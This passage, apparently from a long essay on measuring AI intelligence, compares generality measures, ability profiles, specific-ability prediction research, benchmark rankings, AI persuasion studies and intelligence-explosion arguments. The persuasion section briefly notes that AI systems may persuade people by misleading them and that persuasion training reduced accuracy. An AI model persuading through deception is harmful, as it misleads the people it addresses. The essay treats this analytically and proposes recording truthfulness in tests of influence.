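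If a system solves a share $\psi(h)$ of the tasks of difficulty $h$, its capability $\Psi$ and generality $\Gamma$ are

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Psi\,(2H - \Psi)}}$$

where $H$ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. For a system like Ana, which solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing harder, $H$ is exactly half of $\Psi$, so the bracket is zero and generality is infinite. Any other pattern with the same capability includes harder successes, which raise $H$ and lower generality. On a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

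| Tasks the system solves | Capability $\Psi$ | Average difficulty $H$ | Generality $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 2.5 | infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.14 |

Unlike g, these numbers needn't depend on who else took the test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied them to puzzles in which the solver continues a series of letters. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability. But they were less general than most of the 48 human test-takers, because they missed easy series of other kinds.

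The measure doesn't account for what the tasks are about, so Deep Blue would score as highly general on a test that contained only chess problems. The measure's weakest point is its scale of difficulty. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't hold a conversation. If difficulty means how many people fail a task, the calculator has low generality because it solves hard tasks and fails easy ones. Its generality becomes high if difficulty means how much computing a task needs, because multiplication is then easy and conversation is hard.

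Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want generality to replace intelligence. They argue that evaluators need to assume only that a good system handles many tasks, not that a fixed set of tasks represents intelligence or that a real inner property produces the scores. In their thought experiment, three engineers design robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who optimises for all three games succeeds. The second prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the games have incompatible requirements.

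But incompatible demands would be just as much of a problem for the successful engineer. Dhar and colleagues also allow athletic intelligence to be a list of numbers, and one number per game could describe any robot's results perfectly. So the example isn't evidence against an inner property.

Dhar and colleagues also define generality in two ways, once as average success across tasks and once, following Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, as the inverse of a spread. But their formula for the spread differs from the original. It measures how far the difficulty of each task a system solves lies from the average for those tasks. By that formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 is less general than one that solves everything up to 5, and a system that solves only the tasks between 9 and 10 is more general than either. This is presumably a slip, since they describe generality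 as reliable success on easier tasks, but the original formula is better.

### Profiles of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does consider what the tasks are about. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory has three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper scores AI on ten domains, each worth up to 10 points.

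| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but they illustrate what an ability profile adds to a total score. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new information. Users could partly make up for the missing memory by putting a whole project into a long prompt, but this works badly for jobs that take days or weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile along with the total, because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store new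 information.

Social ability has no domain of its own. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch but nothing social. Hendrycks and colleagues put empathy under general knowledge, reading facial expressions under visual processing, and theory of mind under reasoning. Their lists have no entry for persuading someone or learning from a teacher. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves out acting on one's own initiative and doesn't specify whether performing well in response to prompts is enough.

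The bigger weakness is that the divisions come from differences between people. Psychologists separate visual processing from reasoning because some people are much better at one than at the other. AI abilities may divide differently, and studies of language models' scores have found only one to three clusters. GPT-4 scored zero for auditory processing because it could not take in sound at all, whereas a person with a low score may have a poor ear for rhythm.

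Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework lists learning and social cognition as separate faculties. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name eight basic faculties: perception, generation of output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition (the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately) as composite faculties that draw on the others. One of the contributors is Shane Legg, whose 2007 measure placed all agents on one scale.

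The framework divides learning into six kinds, including learning from rewards, from practice and from watching others. It therefore counts imitation as learning, but counts understanding the person being imitated as social cognition. To measure a faculty, testers would give unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of those adults the system outperformed.

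A system exactly at the human median on all ten faculties matches half the people on each faculty, but far fewer on all ten at once. If scores follow a bell curve and the faculties correlate at 0.5, about as human test scores do, only about one person in 11 scores below the median on all ten, and the system would match only those people on everything. With no correlation between the faculties, the figure would be one in 1,024. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half the people in the sample, which is true for each faculty separately but not necessarily for all ten together.

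The framework's main weakness is that it has no results. Its published profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Kaggle competition to build the evaluations the framework needs.

### Can a profile have a total?

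In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single total score for intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and point out that goals and environments come in countless kinds. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible formula will give a very different number.

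Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to judge an AI system by how closely it resembles people. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it behaves or works like a human one. A strange intelligence combines strengths and weaknesses that rarely occur together in people. For example, an image classifier may recognise a huge range of objects and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence.

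The choice of weights is partly arbitrary, but it doesn't always affect which system ranks higher. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights matter a great deal when each scores higher in some domains, as with GPT-5 and a typical adult. GPT-5 would score 100% if only mathematics counted and 0% if only memory storage did.

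The main weakness of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's proposal is that it offers no measure. If we call a system strange, we know to expect surprises but not where. They also rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that human intellectual skills correlate poorly with one another. That claim conflicts with the positive manifold, though it has more support for some of the abilities Gardner lists than for others.

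### Learning and doing

In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, Eric Drexler instead divides intelligence into the ability to learn and the ability to do things. He writes that we call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults intelligent because of what they can do. An adult with severe amnesia may be an expert but unable to learn anything new. AI developers typically separate the two abilities by training a system first and using it afterwards. Drexler also thinks of intelligence as a resource that people can copy, combine and assign to tasks, rather than as an entity like a person.

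His distinction is probably the most useful in any of these proposals, because it corresponds to a difference in how engineers build AI. But it doesn't cover particular domains or social ability, and he suggests no way to measure either part. Learning and doing have also become less separate. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did both at once when it played unfamiliar games.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that humans are general, put all the emphasis on learning. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They argue that a checklist of existing skills would never end because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited.

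They expect the best systems to be specialists, partly because of negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a system worse at another when both compete for limited capacity. Their concept leaves out the skills a system already has, which are often what a user cares about most. It also gives no special place to social ability.

Goldfeder and colleagues require any good definition to come with a clear metric, but their own metric is incomplete because it doesn't specify which tasks count as useful or what unit "speed" is measured in. The unit matters because AlphaZero learned chess in very little time but needed a very large number of games. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency is more precise on this point.

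### A concept with three parts

These proposals supply most of what we need for a concept with three parts:

- Speed of learning is how little experience a system needs to reach a given standard at an unfamiliar task without help.
- The stock of competence is a list of scores, one for each domain, for what the system can already do.
- Social ability consists of learning from others, modelling them (working out what they know, want and will do) and influencing them, for instance by teaching or negotiating.

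| What to measure | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | Attempts needed to master an invented language or game alone | Attempts, examples and computing needed for the same task, with separate figures for learning in a prompt, through further training and over several weeks |
| Stock of competence | Exams and samples of work in each field, without time to prepare | Unpublished tasks in each field, with a record of the tools allowed |
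| Learning from others | Improvement after a demonstration or lesson, compared with the same time spent practising alone | The same comparison, with a human or AI teacher |
| Modelling others | Accuracy in predicting what particular people believe and will do | The same predictions, about people who don't appear in the training data |
| Influencing others | Results of teaching, persuading and negotiating with strangers | The same tasks, with human partners who know that they may be dealing with an AI |

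The comparison with solitary practice distinguishes the ability to learn from others from learning speed. Suppose Maria needs 40 attempts to master a game alone, but only 10 after watching an expert. Tom needs 20 attempts alone and 15 after watching. Tom learns faster on his own, but Maria benefits much more from watching the expert. Testers should also include some bad teachers, because a good social learner has to judge whom to follow.

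We would need all three parts to choose among these candidates for a job, whose scores are invented:

| Candidate | Score on the first day | Weekly gain alone | Weekly gain with an experienced colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 8 |

A is the best choice for a job of a few weeks because A starts with the most competence. B learns faster and catches up with A after ten weeks. C overtakes A during the sixth week when working with an experienced colleague, but would need 40 weeks to catch up alone. An employer could not learn all this from a single score, because the ranking depends on how long the job lasts and who else works there.

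The parts can be measured separately, but each affects the others over time. A system's current competence comes from its earlier learning, and a language model got most of its competence from what people wrote. Someone who sees that a model knows a lot of medicine can't infer how fast it learned, as Chollet warned, or how well it would learn from a doctor in conversation.

Influence is the hardest part to measure fairly. People's success at persuasion depends on their rank, looks and reputation as well as their skill. An AI system may persuade people by misleading them. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. A test of influence should therefore record both whether the system succeeded and whether it told the truth.

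### Does a strength make up for a weakness?

Armstrong added a small numerical model to *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* to illustrate why the rule for combining parts matters. The model scores social, spatial and scientific ability from 0 to 100. Armstrong defines power as the product of the three scores because Wei Dai had argued that a more general intelligence would overpower any being with a very low ability. He supposes that the profiles (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build.

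A zero anywhere reduces the product, and therefore power, to zero, but the extreme specialist still has the most power in this example. Its power is 2,500, compared with 2,000 for the partly specialised system and 1,000 for the balanced one. This is because the assumption about effort gives the specialist 110 points in total and the balanced system only 30. If every design had to share out the same 30 points, the balanced system would have the highest possible product.

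Power could depend on the three abilities in other ways. Suppose a project needs 100 units each of social, spatial and scientific work, one after another, and a system's score for each ability is the number of units it completes per day. The balanced system takes 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 days, the partly specialised one takes 5 + 5 + 20 = 30, and the specialist takes 1 + 20 + 20 = 41. If the three kinds of work instead form a production line, with every item passing through all three stages, the slowest stage limits how many items are finished per day.

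| Profile | Product | Days for the project | Daily output of the production line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 | 30 | 5 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 | 41 | 5 |

The specialist ranks first by the product but last on the project, and the balanced system is twice as good as either rival on the production line. So we can't say which profile is more powerful without knowing how the work combines the abilities.

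Armstrong also used a numerical example to illustrate his doubt about combining specialists. Combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) achieves only (21, 21, 5), which has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist has alone. A perfect combination would achieve (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. So nearly all the value of teamwork in this model depends on how well the parts communicate, which is another reason to measure social ability.

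Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that a purely narrow tool becomes more general when it works with a human. By the product rule, a tool with the profile (100, 0, 0) has zero power. With a person who contributes 10 to each of the missing abilities, it would have a power of 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. This fits Drexler's picture of intelligence as a resource, and it is a reason to test an AI system together with the people and tools it will work with.

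Hendrycks and colleagues face the same choice of how to combine scores. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, but they average the scores, so ten points for mathematics make up for zero for memory storage. If they used the lowest score instead, as the engine comparison suggests, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, and the result would hide two years of progress. A profile avoids both distortions by reporting each score separately.

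### Earlier divisions of human intelligence

Psychologists have tried to divide human intelligence for almost a century, and most of the parts they proposed turned out to correlate with g, the general factor. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave an account of 56 tests taken by college students, in which he found seven primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability, memory and reasoning, and no need for a general factor. But college students are a selected group with a narrow range of ability, which weakens correlations between test scores. When Thurstone tested schoolchildren a few years later, his seven abilities correlated with one another, and he accepted a general factor above them.

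In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data. He found distinct broad abilities, somewhat like Thurstone's, and a general factor, g, above them. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory builds on this result. Thurstone's separate abilities were therefore real, but he was wrong to think they made g unnecessary.

In 1983 Gardner proposed seven intelligences: language, logic and mathematics, spatial ability, music, bodily skill, understanding others and understanding oneself. He later added an eighth for the natural world. He drew on evidence such as brain injuries and child prodigies rather than correlations between tests, and did not produce a standard test for each intelligence. In 2006 Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight. The tests of language, logic, spatial ability, nature and understanding others all correlated substantially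 with g. The correlations were weaker for music and self-understanding, and weakest for bodily skill.

Robert Sternberg divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities in the 1980s. In 2003 Nathan Brody reanalysed results from Sternberg's own test and found that the three scores correlated substantially with one another and with conventional measures of intelligence. Sternberg's best evidence for a separate practical ability comes from tests of unwritten knowledge about particular jobs, such as how to handle a difficult colleague. In a three-part concept, much of this knowledge would belong to the stock of competence.

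Emotional intelligence, which Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced in 1990, is the most relevant to a social part. Questionnaires that ask people to rate their own emotional skill mostly measure personality. Tests with right and wrong answers, such as questions about what someone in a story probably feels, measure an ability. In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave such tests to 688 students, along with ordinary mental tests. Emotional intelligence fitted well as another broad ability under g. It had a correlation of 0.80 with g, so g accounted for about 64% of the differences in emotional intelligence and left 36% unexplained.

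In people, understanding others is only partly separate from general ability. The measured correlation between the two may be inflated, because many tests of social understanding are written exercises that favour good readers. These tests also barely measure the ability to influence people or learn from them.

Besides correlations, the effects of brain damage can provide evidence that two abilities are separate. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but his IQ stayed above average and he kept much of his earlier knowledge. He also got better with practice at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. His case supports a division between learning and the stock of competence. It also suggests that learning has several parts.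 Burnell and colleagues similarly note that people can lose the ability to learn facts without losing the ability to learn skills.

We can't tell from correlations among healthy people whether a mind could exist without one of these systems, but developers can build such minds. A language model with fixed weights and no notes is more like Molaison than like Thurstone's students. A high correlation between two abilities in humans is therefore not a good reason to merge them in a concept meant for machines.

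### Choosing parts to taste

The freedom to choose parts is also a danger. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so every list of parts reflects what someone values. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which leaves out much unpaid care. Another proposal would test an AI by asking it to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months.

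Two groups can even start from the same theory and reach opposite verdicts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but keeps only five domains and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, which involves perception and movement. Suppose a system without a body scores zero in that domain and 90% in each of the other four. Its total is 45% with this weighting and 72% if all five domains count equally. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, so lacking a body would not lower the system's score under their definition.

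Researchers may also be tempted to add a part whenever a result doesn't fit. Gardner's theory had no obvious rule for stopping at eight. If each of ten tests gets its own part, the parts describe every past result but predict nothing about an eleventh test. The profile is then only a list of scores, and *The Futility of Intelligence* would be right that the word "intelligence" adds nothing.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to take part in deciding which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. That could make the choice of goals fairer, but a vote can't determine whether two abilities go together. Researchers can avoid choosing parts to suit their results by naming the parts before they see any scores. They can use at least two quite different tests for each part, and keep the part only if scores on those tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores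 on tests of other parts. If they want a total score, they can publish how much it changes under other reasonable weights.

The same test applies to social ability. If AI systems that are good at persuading people are no better than other systems at learning from people, the label "social ability" would be misleading, and the concept should list the two skills separately.

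## Does a many-part concept predict better than a single one?

Adding parts to a concept never makes it fit existing results worse, even if the parts are worthless. Suppose we assign ten random numbers to each of 20 AI models, then find the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches the models' scores on a benchmark. On average, the random numbers will seem to explain $10/19$, or about 53%, of the variance in the scores, but they won't help predict the score of a 21st model. With 4,000 people instead of 20 models, ten random numbers would seem to explain only about 0.25% of the variance.

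A large sample therefore makes it much easier to tell whether an extra part is real. For decades, psychologists have used large samples of people to find out whether tests of specific abilities, such as verbal or spatial ability, improve predictions about work and school once g is known.

### Specific abilities at work and school

In the early 1990s Malcolm Ree and James Earles studied US Air Force recruits and concluded, in papers whose titles included the phrase "not much more than g", that specific abilities add little to g in predicting performance. Researchers usually test this by predicting performance from g alone, then adding the specific abilities and measuring how much more of the variance they can explain. *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths* puts the typical gain in this literature at about two percentage points.

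Whether two points is a lot depends on how much g explains, and estimates of g's share have fallen. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports 0.31 from a later analysis of 20th-century data and 0.22 from data from this century. Squaring these correlations shows that g explains 26%, 10% and 5% of the variance in job performance. Two points add little to 26% but a lot to 5%. The figures come from different studies, though, and the gain from specific abilities may have fallen too.

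Kell and Lang (2017), in *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*, reviewed three studies that seem to contradict Ree and Earles. One combined results from a German test originally developed to select civil servants. General ability explained 19% of the variance in job performance, and the specific abilities added 4.4 percentage points. But under another method, relative importance analysis, verbal comprehension was more important than general ability.

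The two methods differ in how they divide the variance that both predictors explain. Suppose that g and verbal ability each correlate at 0.4 with job performance, and at 0.8 with each other. Either one alone explains 16% of the variance in performance, and the two together explain about 17.8%. If we enter g into the regression first, we attribute 16 percentage points to g and 1.8 to verbal ability. The two figures swap if we enter verbal ability first. Relative importance analysis in effect averages the two orders and attributes 8.9 points to each.

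Kell and Lang consider both methods equally appropriate. Defenders of g object that a verbal test score is largely g, so the whole score shouldn't be credited to a specific ability. That dispute affects how performance is explained, but not how well the tests predict it. In the example the total is 17.8% either way, and an employer who already knows an applicant's g gains only 1.8 points from a verbal test. The other two studies have the same limitation. Among 4,039 American soldiers, spatial ability ranked above g for two of three measures of performance. Among military language students, a test of language aptitude ranked first, yet all the narrower tests together added only four points to the prediction of course grades and two to the prediction of oral interview results.

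Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, make a better case for specific abilities, because it is about prediction. They point out that most studies used tests of the abilities closest to g, which could not have added much. If g and a specific ability both correlate with performance at $r$, and with each other at $\rho$, then adding the specific ability raises the explained variance by

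$$r^2 \, \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

In their combined data, quantitative knowledge correlates at 0.85 with general ability, and processing speed at 0.53. General ability correlates at 0.37 with objective measures of job task performance. If both narrower abilities also correlated with performance at $r = 0.37$, adding quantitative knowledge to general ability would explain another 1.1 percentage points of the variance in performance, while adding processing speed would explain another 4.2. So a test can predict performance well and still add very little to a measure of general ability.

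Their meta-analysis of many earlier studies supports this. The abilities least correlated with g added substantially to predictions of performance on job tasks, training results and helpful behaviour at work. In an earlier study they cite, tests of visual processing, auditory processing and speed added eight to ten points to the prediction of training performance. But those tests also involved physical coordination, so the gain may not have come entirely from mental abilities.

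If abilities are separate, each should matter most in jobs that use it. But Nye and colleagues found that abilities that matched the job predicted performance no better than abilities that didn't. According to *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades*, however, a 2024 study found that specific abilities add more beyond g when they match the outcome. Both results could be right, because Nye and colleagues compared simple correlations, which include the contribution of g in every job, whereas the 2024 study measured what the abilities added to g.

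Researchers have done less work of this kind on school performance, and most of it favours g. In 2016 Cucina and colleagues analysed two large American datasets and found that g accounted for much of what ability tests could predict about high-school grades, and specific abilities often added nothing. In an English study, general ability at age 11 correlated with results in all 25 subjects of the national exams at 16. The correlations ranged from 0.42 for art to 0.77 for mathematics, so general ability accounted for about 18% of the variance in art and 59% in mathematics. Other abilities could therefore explain much more of the variance in art than in mathematics, although effort, teaching and luck will account for some of what remains.

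For people, a concept with several parts predicts somewhat better than a single one, and the parts that help most are those least like g. In AI systems, social ability might be such a part, but another test of academic knowledge probably would not be.

### ARC-AGI and practical tasks

AI researchers have much less data of this kind. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI puzzle sets with their ratings on LMArena, a website where users choose the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also looked at three practical tests: OpenBookQA (science questions), StackUnseen (programming questions), and a test of picking out names and similar items from text. They found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores were not necessarily better liked and did not reliably do better on the practical tests. They concluded that intelligence benchmarks are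 poor predictors of general competence.

The comparison appears in graphs, and the correlation is described as "limited" without a coefficient, so it is hard to judge how weak it is. A correlation of 0.3 would be hard to see on a graph of a dozen models, but employers use tests that correlate no more strongly than that with job performance. User preference is also an odd standard, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. If nearly all the models do well on the easier practical tests, there is little difference between them for any score to predict.

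Even a correlation of zero would show only that one set of puzzles is a poor substitute for a general score. It would not show that an average over many benchmarks predicts just as badly, or that a list of separate scores predicts any better. Dhar and colleagues tried neither the average nor the list on their data.

They do offer a mathematical argument for testing systems on many tasks. They derive an upper limit on the gap between a system's measured error and its true error. This limit is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ when learning covers $n$ tasks instead of one, so 25 tasks would shrink it to a fifth. But the result assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. If the 25 tasks were written exams, the limit would give some assurance about how the system would do on a 26th exam, but none about how it would do in a negotiation.

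### Close rivals and distant ones

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch AI's index. But it did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic subjects. In OpenAI's own table, Astra answered 57.2% of the questions correctly with tools, and Fable 5.1 answered 65.0%. OpenAI had no reason to flatter its competitor, so the order is probably right, although the two models may have used different tools.

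In the index's formula, a two-point lead raises a model's expected result on every benchmark, by an amount that depends on the benchmark's slope. With the slopes of WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21), a model two points above one that scores 65% should score 69% and 74%, respectively. If the slope for Humanity's Last Exam is in that range, the index overestimated Astra's result, relative to Fable's, by between 11 and 17 percentage points.

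Errors like this matter much less when the models are far apart. Epoch AI's separate values for Astra in mathematics and software engineering, and for Fable 5.1 in software engineering, are two to four points away from the models' overall values. Suppose that such deviations have a standard deviation of three points, follow a bell curve and are independent between models. The chance that the model with the higher overall value is also better in a randomly chosen field then depends on the gap between them:

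| Gap in overall value | Example | Chance that the higher-rated model is better in a given field |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Astra and Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| 5 points | About four months of progress | 88% |
| 14 points | About a year of progress | More than 99.9% |

Three field values are very weak evidence for the three-point figure, and fields such as art or persuasion may deviate more than mathematics does. But the pattern would be similar if the figure were somewhat larger. A single score is nearly enough to choose between this year's best model and last year's, but only slightly better than a coin toss for choosing between two leading models. Alexander anticipated this when he compared Einstein with a toddler and then with Beethoven.

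Separate scores should therefore predict better for close rivals. Someone who needs a model for programming would do better to use the software-engineering scores, where Fable leads by three points, than the overall ranking. Researchers could fairly easily check whether this advantage holds on new tests. They could calculate overall and field scores from half of the benchmarks, use each to predict which of two close models wins on the other half, and count the errors. If the field scores produced no fewer errors, the extra parts would describe only noise.

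### Persuasion

Persuasion is a harder test for a single score, because written exams hardly cover it. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

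A general score would have predicted the direction of this result, but not how persuasive models would become. Persuading people takes knowledge, fluent language and quick reasoning, and models had been improving at all of these for years. Anyone who believed that abilities rise together should have expected persuasion to rise too. But Epoch AI's scale compares models with one another, so someone had to run the contest to find out whether a model with a score of 150 or 160 could out-argue a champion debater.

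Persuasiveness also appears to depend on things a general score leaves out. In a 2025 study of 19 language models and more than 700 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and had a larger effect than increasing model size. Two models with the same general ability could therefore differ considerably in persuasiveness. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

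That is a good reason to measure influence separately. But these studies didn't test whether persuasive models are also good at learning from people or understanding them, so they don't yet support the idea of a single social ability. A model might win arguments by quickly producing many relevant facts, without any idea of what the other person is thinking.

### What one result tells us about other tasks

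Forecasters rarely have a full set of scores, and more often have one striking success or failure. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against treating a bizarre mistake as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, or a high IQ score as proof that it has a broad range of human abilities.

Their main example of a misleading failure comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A classifier can mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took such errors as a sign that classifiers had not learned the real concepts behind their labels. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. The errors show that a classifier works differently from human vision, but we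 can't tell from them how often it will mislabel an ordinary photograph.

The warning about successes is sound when people compare machines with humans. The evidence that IQ scores correlate with other abilities comes from testing people, so a model with an average adult's score may have few of that adult's other abilities. But the warning is too strict for comparisons between language models. Ilić and Gignac found that these models' scores on different tests correlate strongly, which is a good reason to generalise from one result, at least to other written tests.

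### Does an intelligence explosion need general intelligence?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI becomes good enough at improving AI that each advance helps produce the next. Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* that this idea only requires intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist", not as the mysterious substance that critics sometimes say it assumes. As an analogy, he imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger.

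Alexander thinks small intelligence explosions have already happened. People became clever enough to invent writing, which let them pass on knowledge and become more capable. Later they learned to add iodine to the diet, which prevented a deficiency that lowers IQ. An AI that was better than people at designing computer chips could similarly make larger AI systems possible. He claims only that the idea is coherent, not that an explosion will occur.

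He is right, and his example requires even less than he suggests, because a strong grip would open the box even if the person's legs were weak. Similarly, an AI might speed up AI research with only the abilities needed for that research, while being very bad at selling houses or comforting a child.

But an explosion has to keep going. Suppose that the first improvement has size $a$, and that each one makes possible another that is $r$ times as large. The total is then

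$$a + ar + ar^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. With $r = 0.5$ the total is $2a$, and with $r = 0.9$ it is $10a$. If $r$ is 1 or more, there is no limit until something outside the formula intervenes, such as a shortage of chips. A forecaster therefore needs to know $r$, and no general score for intelligence supplies it. It depends on how much a better chip or a better training method helps with finding the next one. A loose concept is enough to make an intelligence explosion conceivable but not to estimate how likely it is.

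Drexler's approach in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* is more useful for this purpose. He writes that "AI research and development is just a bunch of tasks", and that AI is doing more and more of them. On his view, self-improvement seems exotic only if we picture an AI working on its own "self". In practice, developers build new systems and can use existing ones at every step.

If research is a set of tasks, we can work out how much automating some of them would speed it up. Suppose AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 10.9, with 0.9 days for the automated part and 10 for the rest, so research would go about nine times as fast. If AI took over only half the work, research would go less than twice as fast, however good the AI was at its half. The forecast therefore depends mostly on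 the tasks AI does worst, which can't be identified from an average score. A profile of abilities would at least show where to look for them.

Drexler and Alexander disagree less than their titles suggest, and Drexler was not replying to Alexander. An AI that designs chips for the next AI fits both descriptions, and neither requires a mind that rewrites itself. Drexler's view matters for control, because a pool of separate tools, which people train on data they have chosen, may be easier to manage than one system that decides for itself what to improve. He grants that powerful agents are possible but thinks other arrangements can do as much. Research that people manage closely could still accelerate very quickly if nearly all of the tasks were automated.

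### Does generality have a threshold?

Some people who write about the dangers of AI believe that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. They compare it to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A set of rules either has this property or doesn't, and one that falls slightly short is much less powerful. In their view, language models adapt an enormous stock of ready-made methods to each problem but cannot create really new ones. They think a system that could do so would soon become far more capable than earlier models, and that tests of those models would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

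Critics answer that Turing completeness is a very low bar. Extremely simple systems meet it, and ordinary computers have met it for decades without becoming intelligent. Defenders say that generality also requires the ability to plan with whatever new ideas the system forms. But researchers have combined planning methods with general-purpose computers in many ways without producing a sudden leap.

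The threshold view's bigger problem is that it is hard to test. Its defenders accept that a system might cross the threshold and remain weak for a while. They also argue that success at an unfamiliar game would prove little, because the game might resemble a mixture of games the system already knew, so GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would not change their minds. They would accept the invention of a new field of science as proof, but they expect that only a system far beyond human ability could do that on request. If they are right, the view makes hardly any predictions that we could check in time to act on them.

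The limited evidence slightly favours differences of degree. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose very fast in 2026 but passed through an intermediate stage. However, these scores came from different models, and the scoring method exaggerates jumps. A sudden change in what AI can achieve would not prove that intelligence has a threshold, because steady growth in ability can have very abrupt effects. In the series above, raising $r$ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from $5a$ to $10a$, and raising it by another 0.1 to 1 removes the limit.

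The online essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* instead considers what general intelligence is made of. If it is compact, a single efficient process handles most real-world problems, and getting better at prediction in one field improves prediction in many others. If it is an ensemble, a mind builds or chooses a specialised process for each field. According to the essay, AI should advance much faster in the compact case. In the ensemble case, more effort in any one field brings diminishing returns, and the gains don't spread to other fields.

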